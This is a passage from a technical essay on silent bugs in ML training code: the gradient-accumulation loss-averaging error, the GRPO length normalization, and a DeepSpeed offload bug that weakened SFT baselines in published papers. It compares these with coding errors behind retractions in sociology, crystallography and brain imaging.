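The faulty rule was standard advice. The guide to Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for running training on different hardware, shows a loop that divides each micro-batch's loss by the number of accumulation steps before computing the gradient, which amounts to averaging the micro-batch means. Hugging Face had adopted the same rule in November 2018 for a forerunner of Transformers, which until then had not averaged over the steps.

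For some kinds of training the rule is exact. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative makes one prediction per review, so micro-batches of eight reviews each contain eight losses. In an early forum thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the scaling was "plain wrong". The reply was that the loss was usually an average over the examples in the batch, and that averaging over the steps was the natural extension. That reasoning holds for classifying film reviews, but a language model makes a prediction for every token, and texts differ in length, so its micro-batches can contain different numbers of losses.

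The difference also went unnoticed in pretraining because developers usually pack the data, joining documents end to end and cutting the result into pieces of equal length, say 4,096 tokens. With no padding and no prompt to mask, every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, so the two rules give the same result. Limozin and colleagues trace the error in SFT code to pretraining code that relied on these equal counts. In SFT, the number of answer tokens varies from example to example, so the error affects almost every step.

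### From the first report to the fix

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits someone named Zhaofeng with discovering the error in 2021. Other users then ran into it, including one who was training a model to caption images and posted *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch* on the PyTorch forum. With the same 64 examples, the first loss was 4.0953 when the user processed 16 at a time and 4.0978 when processing 4 at a time. A difference of 0.06% is easy to attribute to rounding.

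A GitHub user called Atry correctly diagnosed the error in *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, an issue posted on the Transformers tracker about 9,500 entries before the fixes. Atry's example had one text of 11 tokens and another of 101. The model doesn't predict the first token of a text, which leaves 10 and 100 predictions, so each token in the short text produced a gradient ten times too large relative to a token in the long one.

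The maintainers agreed that the description was correct. But each model in Transformers computed its own loss without access to the other micro-batches. Changing every model to sum its losses instead of averaging them would have broken other people's code, and one reply ruled it out as "a big breaking change". Another reply pointed out that the library already divided by the number of steps, and that automatic tests confirmed that a large batch and an accumulated one gave the same results. The tests presumably used data for which the two rules agree. Another user later reported much worse results with gradient accumulation and called the problem critical. After a period without comments, an automatic message marked the issue as stale.

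In October 2024, Benjamin Marie rediscovered the error by showing that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth reproduced this with batches of 16 examples, which they processed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 at a time. Other researchers had already found that adding the gradients at higher precision didn't remove the difference, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors were building up. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, so the division had to be at fault.

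They also checked whether the error changed the trained weights. The distance between the weights from accumulated and full-batch training grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased. Their fix reduced it more than tenfold, leaving a little rounding error. The faulty loss was too high in all their tests, but it would be too low in a batch where the long texts are harder per token. They tried to prove in their post that it is always too high, but their proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which makes short texts harder per token by definition.

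Unsloth published its fix on 15 October, and two days later reported that it had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for Transformers. In the new version, the training loop first counts the tokens in all the micro-batches, then passes the total to the loss function, which divides the sum of the token losses by it. This largely avoids the breaking change that the maintainers had feared, since a model can still return an average when it isn't given a count. The change still took work, because Transformers repeats much of its code from model to model. A commenter in a Hacker News thread, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, complained that the fix would have to be applied to every model separately.

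### Repairs to the repair

The correction introduced new errors. A user of Transformers 4.46.1 noticed that the loss became much larger with gradient accumulation and asked about it in a Hugging Face forum post, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*. The code was multiplying the loss by the number of accumulation steps. The extra factor disappeared when the user installed the development version.

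Another mistake was easier to notice because it could stop training on several graphics processors with an error message. The code returned the token count in a form tied to one processor instead of as an ordinary whole number. Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer* corrected this.

People who had written their own loss functions now had to know which part of the program did the dividing. One of them, jiosephlee, wrote in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* that "it's not entirely clear to me what the issue is" and asked whether a custom loss should divide by the new count. Anyone who guessed wrong could introduce a silent error into code that had worked before.

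Part of the error lasted until 2026 because the 2024 change did not cover the separate loss code for label smoothing, an option that makes a model less certain of its predictions. In a development version of Transformers 5.13, splitting a batch of 8 into 8 steps with this option made the gradients about nine times too large.

In May 2026, *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the token count. The code had included the first token of each text, which the model never predicts. For an unmasked text of 100 tokens, this made the loss 1% too small. The mistake had no effect when the prompt was masked, because the mask already excluded the first token.

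Other libraries took longer to make even the first correction. According to Limozin and colleagues, verl fixed the error in November 2025, 13 months after Unsloth's post. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026, the latest date covered by a published account of either library. By then, Limozin and colleagues had submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. In their tests, the error lowered scores by less than one point on average, so few users would have noticed it from their results.

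NVIDIA designed its library, NeMo RL, to avoid the problem. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* works through an example in which a batch of 16 tokens is split into micro-batches of 10 and 6, and explains that calculating the loss for each micro-batch requires the number of tokens in the others.

### Dividing by the length of an answer

RL code has a related problem within single answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the published formulas for PPO and GRPO with the code that people were using. In their notation, PPO adds up a term for each token of an answer, while GRPO also divides the sum by the number of tokens in that answer:

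PPO: Σₜ ℓₜ

GRPO: (1/|o|) Σₜ ℓₜ

Here |o| is the length of the answer, and ℓₜ, the term for token t, is roughly the advantage times the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one.

The division makes the strength of the training signal on each token depend on the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, each token receives −0.006 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0006 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model tends to make its wrong answers longer. If a right answer has an advantage of 1.7, each token receives 0.017 when the answer is 100 tokens long and 0.0017 when it is 1,000 tokens long, so training favours short right answers.

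Liu and colleagues argue that the division may be part of the reason that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO and no SFT, gave steadily longer answers as training went on. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

They tested this by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. With both methods, answers got longer as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had slowed down, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, at similar accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the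 model nearly always or almost never gets right.

GRPO's published formula divides by length, so code that follows it is correct even if the formula is poor. PPO's formula has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open PPO implementations they examined: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Such code already divided by length before the GRPO paper appeared. Liu and colleagues suspect that the division came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it only rescales the loss.

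The last two of these projects had used PPO to reproduce DeepSeek's approach and had also seen answers grow longer. Their code contained the same division, so even though they used a different algorithm, their results were not fully independent evidence that RL makes models reason at greater length.

Since then, some libraries have made the averaging rule a setting. TRL's GRPO trainer offers a "grpo" loss that divides by each answer's length, a "dapo" loss that averages over tokens, and a "dr_grpo" loss. verl passes the averaging rule to its PPO loss function as an option, and *Loss Types*, a page in the documentation of the Swift training library, gives a separate formula for each method. But TRL users can still run into the older problem. In its notes on one recipe that uses the "dapo" loss, Hugging Face warns that, under gradient accumulation, the loss is averaged over the tokens in each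 batch rather than over those in the whole accumulated batch.

### An error or a choice

A commenter in the Hacker News thread defended the original averaging rule as "a feature, not a bug", because it gives every example equal weight, whereas the corrected rule gives every token equal weight. The argument is reasonable. If a dataset contains a thousand short factual answers and a hundred long essays, averaging over tokens lets the essays dominate training, although a developer may care just as much about each short answer. *Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a 2025 post on Hugging Face's forum, describes an evaluation that averaged within each text first.

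Research on training objectives doesn't establish that averaging over tokens is right either. Yuan et al. (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, showed that a model trained on an average of separate losses can do substantially worse on the measure its developers care about if that measure applies to the whole dataset. By this reasoning, the right average depends on how the developer will judge the model.

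Another commenter replied that averaging over tokens maximises the probability of the training data, while the old rule raises some probabilities to arbitrary powers. That is a good argument if the aim is to model the data as it stands, but a developer may instead want to give short answers more weight.

A more serious objection is that the old rule gives examples equal weight only when each micro-batch contains a single example. Consider two answers of 10 tokens and two of 90:

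| How the code processes the four answers | Weight of each short answer | Weight of each long answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, averaging over tokens | 5% | 45% |
| One at a time, old rule | 25% | 25% |
| Two at a time, a short one with a long one, old rule | 5% | 45% |
| Two at a time, short ones together and long ones together, old rule | 25% | 25% |

With two answers per micro-batch, the weight of a short answer changes fivefold depending on which other answer is shuffled in with it. The weights also depend on how many answers fit in the processor's memory, so two laboratories with the same data and settings but different hardware would train towards different objectives, an effect no developer would intend. A developer who wants equal weight per example can average within each example first, so that micro-batch size makes no difference.

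Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* also makes clear what the code should do, describing the result of four accumulated steps as the "same update" as a batch four times the size. The tests that the maintainers mentioned to Atry were meant to check for this too. The old rule didn't produce the same update, so it was an error, whatever the merits of weighting examples equally. According to Daniel Han, writing on Reddit as danielhanchen (2024), a 2017 paper showed that the two methods agree in expectation, and people came to believe that they agreed exactly.

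The same test applies to the RL cases. Dividing by length was an error in the PPO code because it contradicted the formula and nobody had announced it. In TRL today it is a choice, since users select it by name. But a named option is safe only if people agree on what the name means. A TRL contributor proposed making the "dapo" loss average within each prompt first, arguing that the DAPO paper required it. Hugging Face, however, lists a token-level loss among DAPO's main components. A maintainer who accepted such a proposal without checking the paper could introduce an error into correct code.

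### Three years without a fix

This error was harder to fix than to find, whereas Torvalds thought that finding a bug was the harder part. The correct formula was never in doubt. By the time Marie looked at the error, several people had seen the symptom and at least one had publicly explained the cause, with numbers anyone could check by hand.

Part of the explanation is that the people who understood the error, such as Atry, could not change the code. Only the maintainers could change the loss, which dozens of models shared, and the obvious fix would have broken other projects. Their tests also seemed to show that nothing needed fixing. A test on two texts of different lengths would have failed immediately and made the report much harder to dismiss.

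The reports in October 2024 contained little new mathematics. But Marie and the Hans had loss curves that should have matched and visibly did not, and Unsloth had a working trainer that other developers could copy. The story also reached a large audience within days, which probably mattered as much as the diagnosis, since Atry's earlier diagnosis was also correct.

Publicising the error did not get it fixed in every library. OpenRLHF and verl have their own loss code, so updating Transformers could not fix the error there, and somebody had to recognise it again in each project. The time it takes to discover such an error is therefore a poor measure of how long it lasts. The first correct report came in 2021 at the latest, and most of the delay in fixing the error came after that.

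## The DeepSpeed error that weakened a baseline in several papers

Besides the averaging error, OpenRLHF's training runs were affected by another silent error, in the underlying DeepSpeed library, that made some runs discard most of their gradients. Limozin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that this error had lowered SFT's scores in papers that compared new methods against SFT as a baseline. The new methods ran on other code that didn't have the error, so they looked better than they were.

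### How the gradients were lost

The error affected people who saved graphics memory by moving the optimizer to the computer's main memory. As *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) explains, the graphics processor then works with 16-bit copies of the weights, while the ordinary processor (the CPU) updates a more precise 32-bit master copy in main memory. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per number, the master copy and the two averages take up 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

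The graphics processor still computes the gradients, so DeepSpeed has to copy them to main memory before each update. If a batch consists of four micro-batches with gradients g₁ to g₄, it should copy the first and add the other three. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the faulty code copied a gradient only when its micro-batch counter stood at 0. In simplified form:

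if counter = 0: copy the gradient to main memory
if counter > 0: do nothing

The update therefore used

g₁ instead of g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄

This happened when a user turned on CPU offloading and split the batch into more than one micro-batch in stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's method of dividing the optimizer's data among processors. The same stages worked correctly without offloading. TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory inherited the error, but verl did not.

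One affected paper, *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), proposed a training method called LUFFY and compared it with SFT. The project's instructions (LUFFY, 2025) give the exact command for the SFT baseline, which runs in OpenRLHF with ZeRO stage 2 and offloading, using batches of 64 examples on eight processors. Each processor handles one example at a time, so each update takes eight micro-batches. With the faulty code, only 8 of the 64 examples would have affected the update.

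The baseline made three passes through about 45,000 examples. Only about 17,000 of those 135,000 readings would have affected the model. If the program reshuffled the examples before each pass, about two thirds of the examples (7/8 × 7/8 × 7/8) would never have affected the model. Yan and colleagues report that SFT took 24 hours on the eight processors, so most of that computing would have gone into gradients that DeepSpeed discarded.

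### Why the loss still fell

The examples come in random order, so the first micro-batch is a random sample of the batch. Its gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the full batch's gradient. It is noisier, because an average over 8 examples has about 2.8 times the random variation of an average over 64, but it can still train a model.

The gradients were also too small, but Adam divides its running average of the gradients by a measure of their recent size, so the updates hardly change if all the gradients shrink by the same factor. The LUFFY baseline would have behaved roughly like SFT with a batch size of 8, an eighth of the data and a learning rate chosen for batches of 64. Such a run learns less than it should, but its loss falls normally. The program's log recorded the small gradients, but a user would have needed to compare them with those from a correct run to know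 that they were small.

### A repair that caused the error

The error entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 through a change meant to fix gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* describes a counter that ran 1, 2, 3, 4 during the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 during every later one, so the code copied gradients at the wrong times. The change made the counter consistent, but its new condition for copying and adding gradients left out every micro-batch after the first.

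Alexis Limozin, then a master's student, submitted the correction 19 months later, as a first contribution to the project. According to DeepSpeed's release notes, it reached users in version 0.19.0. The correction's description says that someone had already pointed out the error in a comment on the 2024 change, so the first correct report came before April 2026. As with Atry's report of the averaging error, people kept using the faulty code after someone had publicly identified the problem.

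Version 0.19.0 also fixed a closely related error, described in DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*. When a program computed several gradients for one update without using the library's normal accumulation setting, DeepSpeed kept only the last gradient. In a small test, the error put some weights off by 0.002, twice the learning rate, and the fix reduced the difference to less than a hundred-millionth. The contributor added tests that compare offloaded training with ordinary training, including one to catch Limozin's error if it returns.

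DeepSpeed had another silent error from version 0.18.6 onwards, which left part of the gradient out of the average across processors. With eight processors and four micro-batches, the bias equals 22% of a step's gradient. Users could notice this one because loss curves diverged between settings that should have been equivalent. So many errors in one small area suggest that the code is fragile, though people may also have looked harder after the first was found. Several of the corrections in version 0.19.0 came from first-time contributors, as Raymond would have predicted.

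### Five new methods and their baselines

Developers usually train reasoning models with SFT first and then RL. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, where the model learns from both its own attempts and a stronger model's worked answers. LUFFY, one such method, uses seven answers from the model and one from DeepSeek-R1 for each question. Yan and colleagues argued that RL alone mostly strengthens what a model can already do, and that SFT teaches "superficial and rigid imitation".

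Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, proposed a method called ReLIFT. It mainly uses RL, but sets aside the questions that the model gets wrong in every attempt and applies SFT to those. Limozin and colleagues examined these two methods and three others, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT. All five papers reported gains over SFT or over SFT followed by RL, but their baselines had different problems:

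| Method | Source of the SFT baseline | Likely reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | OpenRLHF | Both software errors |
| ReLIFT | Llama-Factory, exact configuration not released | Probably the same errors |
| Prefix-RFT | Scores taken from the LUFFY paper | Both software errors, inherited |
| SRFT | Its own run, with a tenth of the others' learning rate | Poor settings |
| HPT | Not described, beyond an effort to follow earlier work | Unknown |

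The software errors therefore can't explain the weak baselines in all five papers. SRFT's low learning rate was enough to produce a poor score even without an error in the code. There is good evidence that a software error affected LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, and fairly good evidence that one affected ReLIFT.

### Repairing one error at a time

To measure each error separately, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on about 46,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They used three random seeds and kept the settings fixed while they repaired OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed step by step. They also ran the same training in verl. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge:

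| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed with both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging error repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer error repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimizer error lowered the score by about 5 points and the averaging error by less than 1. The first four rows differ only in their repairs, so the settings can't account for the improvement. The agreement with verl is also reassuring, because verl has its own loss code and a different system for dividing up the optimizer. If the repaired software still had another large error, verl would have to contain one that lowered the score by about the same amount.

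The published baselines only partly match these results. Ma and colleagues had reported 49.0 for SFT on the same six tests, within a point of the run with both errors. That supports the suspicion about their setup, although nobody outside the group can check the configuration. Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores on these tests average 44.4, about four points below the run with both errors.

Hardware could explain some of that difference. Limozin and colleagues had 16 processors. If they also gave each processor one example at a time, a batch of 64 made only four micro-batches, and the faulty code used a quarter of the examples instead of an eighth. The error would then do more damage in setups with fewer processors. Differences in testing or software versions could also matter, so the DeepSpeed error may not explain the whole gap between 44.4 and 54.0.

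### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then added RL after the corrected SFT, all in verl. The table compares their results for Qwen with those that Yan and colleagues had published. The mathematics column averages six tests, and the last column averages three tests in other subjects:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, published in 2025 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
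| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then RL, published in 2025 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, published in 2025 | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In the original comparison, LUFFY scored 1.9 points higher in mathematics than SFT followed by RL. After the correction, it scored 6.9 points lower, and even SFT alone did better than LUFFY. SRFT had the best mathematics score of the five mixed-policy methods, 53.2, which is 3.8 points below the corrected score for SFT followed by RL. SRFT still led in the other subjects, with 62.5.

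The claim about compute changed too. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY needed only 59% of the processor time of SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues cut the RL stage from 500 steps to 50, with a higher learning rate, and still averaged 55.6 in mathematics. They estimated that this shorter version needed 3.63 × 10¹⁹ calculations, a little over half of LUFFY's 6.65 × 10¹⁹.

Some of what Yan and colleagues said about SFT still holds after the correction. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, SFT alone scored 24.7 before the correction and 24.6 after it, compared with 39.9 for LUFFY. Training on worked mathematics answers seems to carry over poorly to some other subjects. But 50 steps of RL after SFT raised the score to 39.6, so starting with SFT did not cause a lasting weakness.

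The 8.8-point improvement in SFT followed by RL is larger than the 5.7 points that the two repairs added to SFT. The RL stages also differed, because Limozin and colleagues used a newer version of GRPO that lets the probability of a good answer rise further in one update. A cleaner test of the errors' effect would also apply the same RL stage to the faulty SFT model. The result still shows that a well-run standard method beats the published alternatives in mathematics, which the papers had denied.

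With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model at mathematics, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, while the best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5 and LUFFY 14.4. The DeepSpeed error probably accounts for little of this gap. Limozin and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the problems. They argue that Llama rarely solves one before SFT, so RL gives it almost no rewards to learn from. In their runs, LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30% of the possible training reward, whereas the model trained with SFT first began RL at about 60%.

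The Llama baselines also differed in ways unrelated to bugs. Ma and colleagues found the full dataset too hard for Llama and used 11,000 problems with shorter solutions, a lower learning rate and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Their SFT model scored 28.6 on the MATH-500 test, compared with 68.4 for Limozin and colleagues' model. The scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT came from their own papers, which used another prompt format. The 22-point lead therefore comes from comparing whole training recipes and is weak evidence of how much harm a silent error does.

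Limozin and colleagues tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and trained them only on mathematics. Larger models or other tasks, such as programming, might give different results. They also concede that mixed-policy training might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. None of the five papers had tried this, because their methods were meant to replace the two-stage approach.

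### Why the error favoured the new methods

LUFFY's code was based on verl, as Yan and colleagues note, but its SFT baseline ran in OpenRLHF, so the error affected the baseline but not LUFFY. It also weakened the published combination of SFT and RL, because the RL stage started from the damaged SFT model. According to the LUFFY instructions, the group planned to move the SFT code into the project. If the group had done that with verl's optimizer code before running the baseline, the error would not have affected it.

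This split between libraries was an accident, but people react differently to an error in a baseline than to one in a new method. Inventors look for a bug when their method scores five points less than they expect, but if the baseline scores five points too low, their method looks like a success. The low baseline score may also fit what they already believe, in this case that SFT teaches shallow imitation.

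This can strongly distort the published record, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 groups each test a new method that is no better than the baseline. Each side of each comparison has an independent 10% chance of an error that lowers its score by 5 points, and scores do not otherwise vary. In 90 projects only the baseline has the error, so the new method appears to be 5 points better. In another 90 only the new method has it, and those groups either find the bug or give up. If groups publish only when they see a gain, all 90 published papers will report an improvement that comes from a faulty baseline, even though errors were equally common on both sides.

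This can happen to careful researchers. Yan and colleagues took their SFT settings from Open R1, a project that had used them to reproduce a strong DeepSeek model. Ma and colleagues tried three batch sizes and two learning rates for their baseline before choosing a batch of 64, the smallest of the three. If their setup had the error, it could have misled this search, because a larger batch would have meant more micro-batches with only the first one counting. The model would then have made fewer updates without learning from more examples in each. Tuning the settings is a good way to avoid an unfairly weak baseline, but it can't restore the gradients this error drops.

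The low SFT scores in these papers were not fully independent. Prefix-RFT took its baseline scores from LUFFY, and ReLIFT got a similarly low score with another library that also depends on DeepSpeed.

None of the five groups seems to have published a reply or a correction by late 2026. In August, the NeurIPS page for the paper by Yan and colleagues carried no notice, and the published ReLIFT paper still gives 49.0 for SFT. Both papers had gone through review before Limozin and colleagues reported the error, so their authors could hardly have mentioned it. It remains unclear whether they accept the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues could settle part of the question by releasing their baseline's configuration.

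## Whether a correction reaches the results built on the error

DeepSpeed's correction protects everyone who trains with version 0.19.0 or later. It does nothing for a model that somebody trained with an earlier version, or for a paper that reports that model's score. For those to change, other people have to act:

| Step | Who has to act | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the shared code | Maintainers | Nobody reports the error, or the fix would break other projects |
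| Publish a new version | Maintainers | Usually little |
| Upgrade | Users and dependent projects | They require an old version or keep their own copy of the code |
| Rerun the experiments | Authors of papers | Cost, lost settings, students who have left |
| Put a notice on the paper | Authors and publishers | They don't know about the error or think it too small |
| Replace the model | Whoever released it | Other people have already downloaded it |

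As a hypothetical example, if 80% of results got through each of the five steps after the fix, only about a third would be fully corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for training libraries. Other sciences have more experience with faulty code, and their retractions (formal withdrawals of papers by journals) show where corrections tend to stop.

### One line in a study of divorce

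In March 2015, the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham used data on 2,701 marriages from a long-running survey of older Americans to report that a marriage was more likely to end in divorce if the wife fell seriously ill, but not if the husband did. Newspapers in the United States and Britain covered the result. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) reports that I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, who were studying divorce with the same survey, couldn't understand why 32% of the couples in the paper had divorced when their own estimate was 5%. They wrote to Karraker, who sent them the code the same day, and they found a mistake in one line.

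The line of code recorded a divorce whenever a variable for either spouse was not zero. The statistics program stored a missing answer as a special value, which is also not zero, so the code counted people who had left the survey as divorced. The corrected line also required that neither value be missing. It counted 6% of the marriages as having ended in divorce, and the survey had lost track of another 35%.

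The journal retracted the paper in July and published a corrected version in September, with explanations from the authors and the editor. According to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015), the difference between husbands and wives disappeared when Karraker and Latham considered all the illnesses together, and remained only for heart problems. The heart result is weak evidence because they looked at four illnesses. Even if none made a real difference, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would give a 19% chance of at least one positive result.

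The correction took about six months and covered the code, the analysis and the paper. It was easy in some ways, because the error affected a single paper, the authors had kept their code and were willing to share it, and no other paper had cited theirs by July. The news coverage was harder to correct. The Huffington Post updated its article and the Washington Post wrote a follow-up, but years later, readers commenting on Retraction Watch's first report were still complaining that people repeated the original claim.

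### Five papers and a reversed sign

Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California had to make a much larger correction. Between 2001 and 2005 it published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that carry substances across the cell membrane. According to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, these papers had been cited 729 times by the time of the retractions.

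The laboratory used X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of atoms from the spots that X-rays produce after passing through a crystal. The spots come in pairs of nearly equal brightness. The small difference within a pair, called the anomalous difference, helps to turn the spots into a three-dimensional map of the protein:

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

Here the numbers h, k and l identify a spot, and |F| is calculated from its brightness. A home-made program that did this calculation swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every Δ.

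In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) deliberately repeated the mistake with data from two other proteins. Crystallography software first locates a few heavy atoms, and two mirror-image arrangements fit the data equally well. With correct data, only the true arrangement leads to a readable map, but with reversed data only the mirror image does, so the map shows the whole protein mirrored. The usual quality statistics hardly differed from those for correct data. As in OpenAI's 2019 run, one reversal alone would have produced nonsense, but two together produced a plausible-looking result.

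Sharper data would have exposed the mistake, because the protein's spirals twisted opposite to the normal direction in the map. But the first MsbA structure had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which makes the direction very hard to see. Chang's team fitted an ordinary protein model into the mirrored map and also connected parts of the chain wrongly.

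The model fitted the data badly, which the team attributed to disorder in the crystal. They replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies. That reduced the error by 7 percentage points on data held back from the fitting. But the gap between this error and the error on the fitted data grew from 7 to 11 points, a sign that the extra copies were fitting noise.

Some specialists had doubts from the start because biochemical experiments pointed to a different shape. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The proof came in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland published the structure of a related protein that agreed with the biochemistry and contradicted Chang's. Chang then traced the problem to the program. He retracted his three *Science* papers that December,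 and the other two papers were retracted later.

The crystallographer Brian Matthews doubted that a reversed sign alone could explain all this. In passages quoted in Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud*, he argued that a mirrored map "should immediately signal that an error had occurred", and that someone with anomalous data should never have to choose between a map and its mirror image. He also pointed out that the team had discounted extraordinarily high error values.

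Jeffrey's tests answer part of this objection by showing that the sign change can produce a consistent map with good statistics. But Jeffrey agrees that the team should have noticed the problem when interpreting the map, and finds it hard to understand how it lasted through five papers. Jeffrey thinks the team paid more attention to getting its fit statistics into a publishable range than to checking the model against the map. Outsiders couldn't examine the program's source code because it was unavailable. The reversed sign probably caused the initial error, but the error was published because people explained away the warnings that followed.

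The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, moved all five entries to its section for obsolete ones, and the laboratory published corrected structures in late 2007. But it deposited coordinates for only one atom per amino acid, which made the new structures hard for others to check.

The damage to other people's work was harder to undo. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, writes that other laboratories had spent five years interpreting their data using the wrong structures. Some scientists couldn't publish results that contradicted those structures, and Petsko knew of at least one whose grant application failed for that reason. These scientists could be proved right by a retraction, but they couldn't recover the lost grant or time.

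The program may also have affected other laboratories. Dima, a member of a crystallographers' mailing list, noted that Chang had reportedly inherited the program from another laboratory and asked whether that laboratory's structures contained the same error. Readers couldn't tell from published papers who had used it. The 2001 paper, for example, named only standard software for its data processing.

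### The error in AFNI

The brain-imaging error mentioned earlier was in 3dClustSim, a program in the widely used AFNI package. Researchers who compare brain scans look for clusters of neighbouring points where activity seems to change, but some clusters appear by chance. 3dClustSim estimates how large a cluster must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For 15 years it based this estimate on an image that was too small. A smaller image contains fewer chance clusters, so the program set the required size too low.

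A rough calculation with an invented number gives a sense of scale. Suppose the program searched only 80% of the real volume and chose a cluster size that would give a 5% chance of a false result there. Over the whole volume, the chance would be

1 − 0.95^(1/0.8) = 6.2%

The AFNI bug caused a real error, but a small one compared with the figure that made the news. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues reported that common methods for analysing clusters could give at least one false result in up to 70% of analyses, and they mentioned the bug in the same paper. Many news reports blamed the bug for the whole problem. Eklund's team attributed the 70% mainly to a wrong assumption about how noise is spread across a scan, and *Cluster failure revisited* again gave the structure of the noise as the best explanation.

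Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, argued that Eklund and colleagues had exaggerated the bug's effect. Cox and Chen's group maintains AFNI and so had an interest in minimizing the effect, but the distinction between the bug and the noise assumption is sound. Eklund and colleagues first estimated that the wider problem might affect 40,000 studies. They later reduced the estimate to 3,500, but by then many people had read the larger number.

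AFNI's developers fixed the code in May 2015, before Eklund and colleagues published their paper. AFNI's teaching slides list that fix, followed by three new methods for the wider problem. The fix and the new methods help people who are about to analyse a scan. To correct the older literature, somebody would have to find every paper that used the faulty program and rerun its analysis.

Even finding the affected papers is difficult. A commentary on Stanford's reproducibility site describes a growing number of papers that did most of their analysis in other packages and used AFNI's tool only for this last step. It attributes this to the tool giving "better results", meaning more of them passed the test for significance. If so, the error drew researchers to the tool. The commentary also asks authors to report their software version, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a paper used the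 faulty one.

### What retraction notices record

These cases are well known because they are unusual. *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis*, by Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, covers a broader set of 884 retraction notices for medical research papers published between 2011 and January 2020. It excludes papers with signs of gross misconduct, such as invented data.

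Problems with obtaining data, such as contaminated samples or misidentified mice, appeared in 42% of the notices. Problems with preparing or analysing data appeared in 28%, and 4% of the notices described both kinds. The 28% includes both coding errors and poor choices of statistical method. Some errors were as simple as a flipped sign or, in one paper, swapped experimental and control groups.

The median time from publication to retraction was one year. The authors formally retracted the paper in 58% of cases and started the process in 40%. (The 40% comes from the study's table, but its abstract gives 58% as the share that authors started.) Readers, letters to the editor and outside investigations together started it in 12%, and 31% of the notices had no information on how the process started.

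Outsiders probably find more errors than these numbers show. The official notice for the divorce study, for instance, says only that the authors had retracted it, and doesn't mention that Lin and Brown had found the mistake. But authors still matter when someone else finds the error, because they have the data and can redo the analysis. In October 2026, the journal PLOS One retracted a study of sleep and illness after the corresponding author reported coding errors. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that sleep duration was no longer associated with any condition once the authors had corrected the coding.

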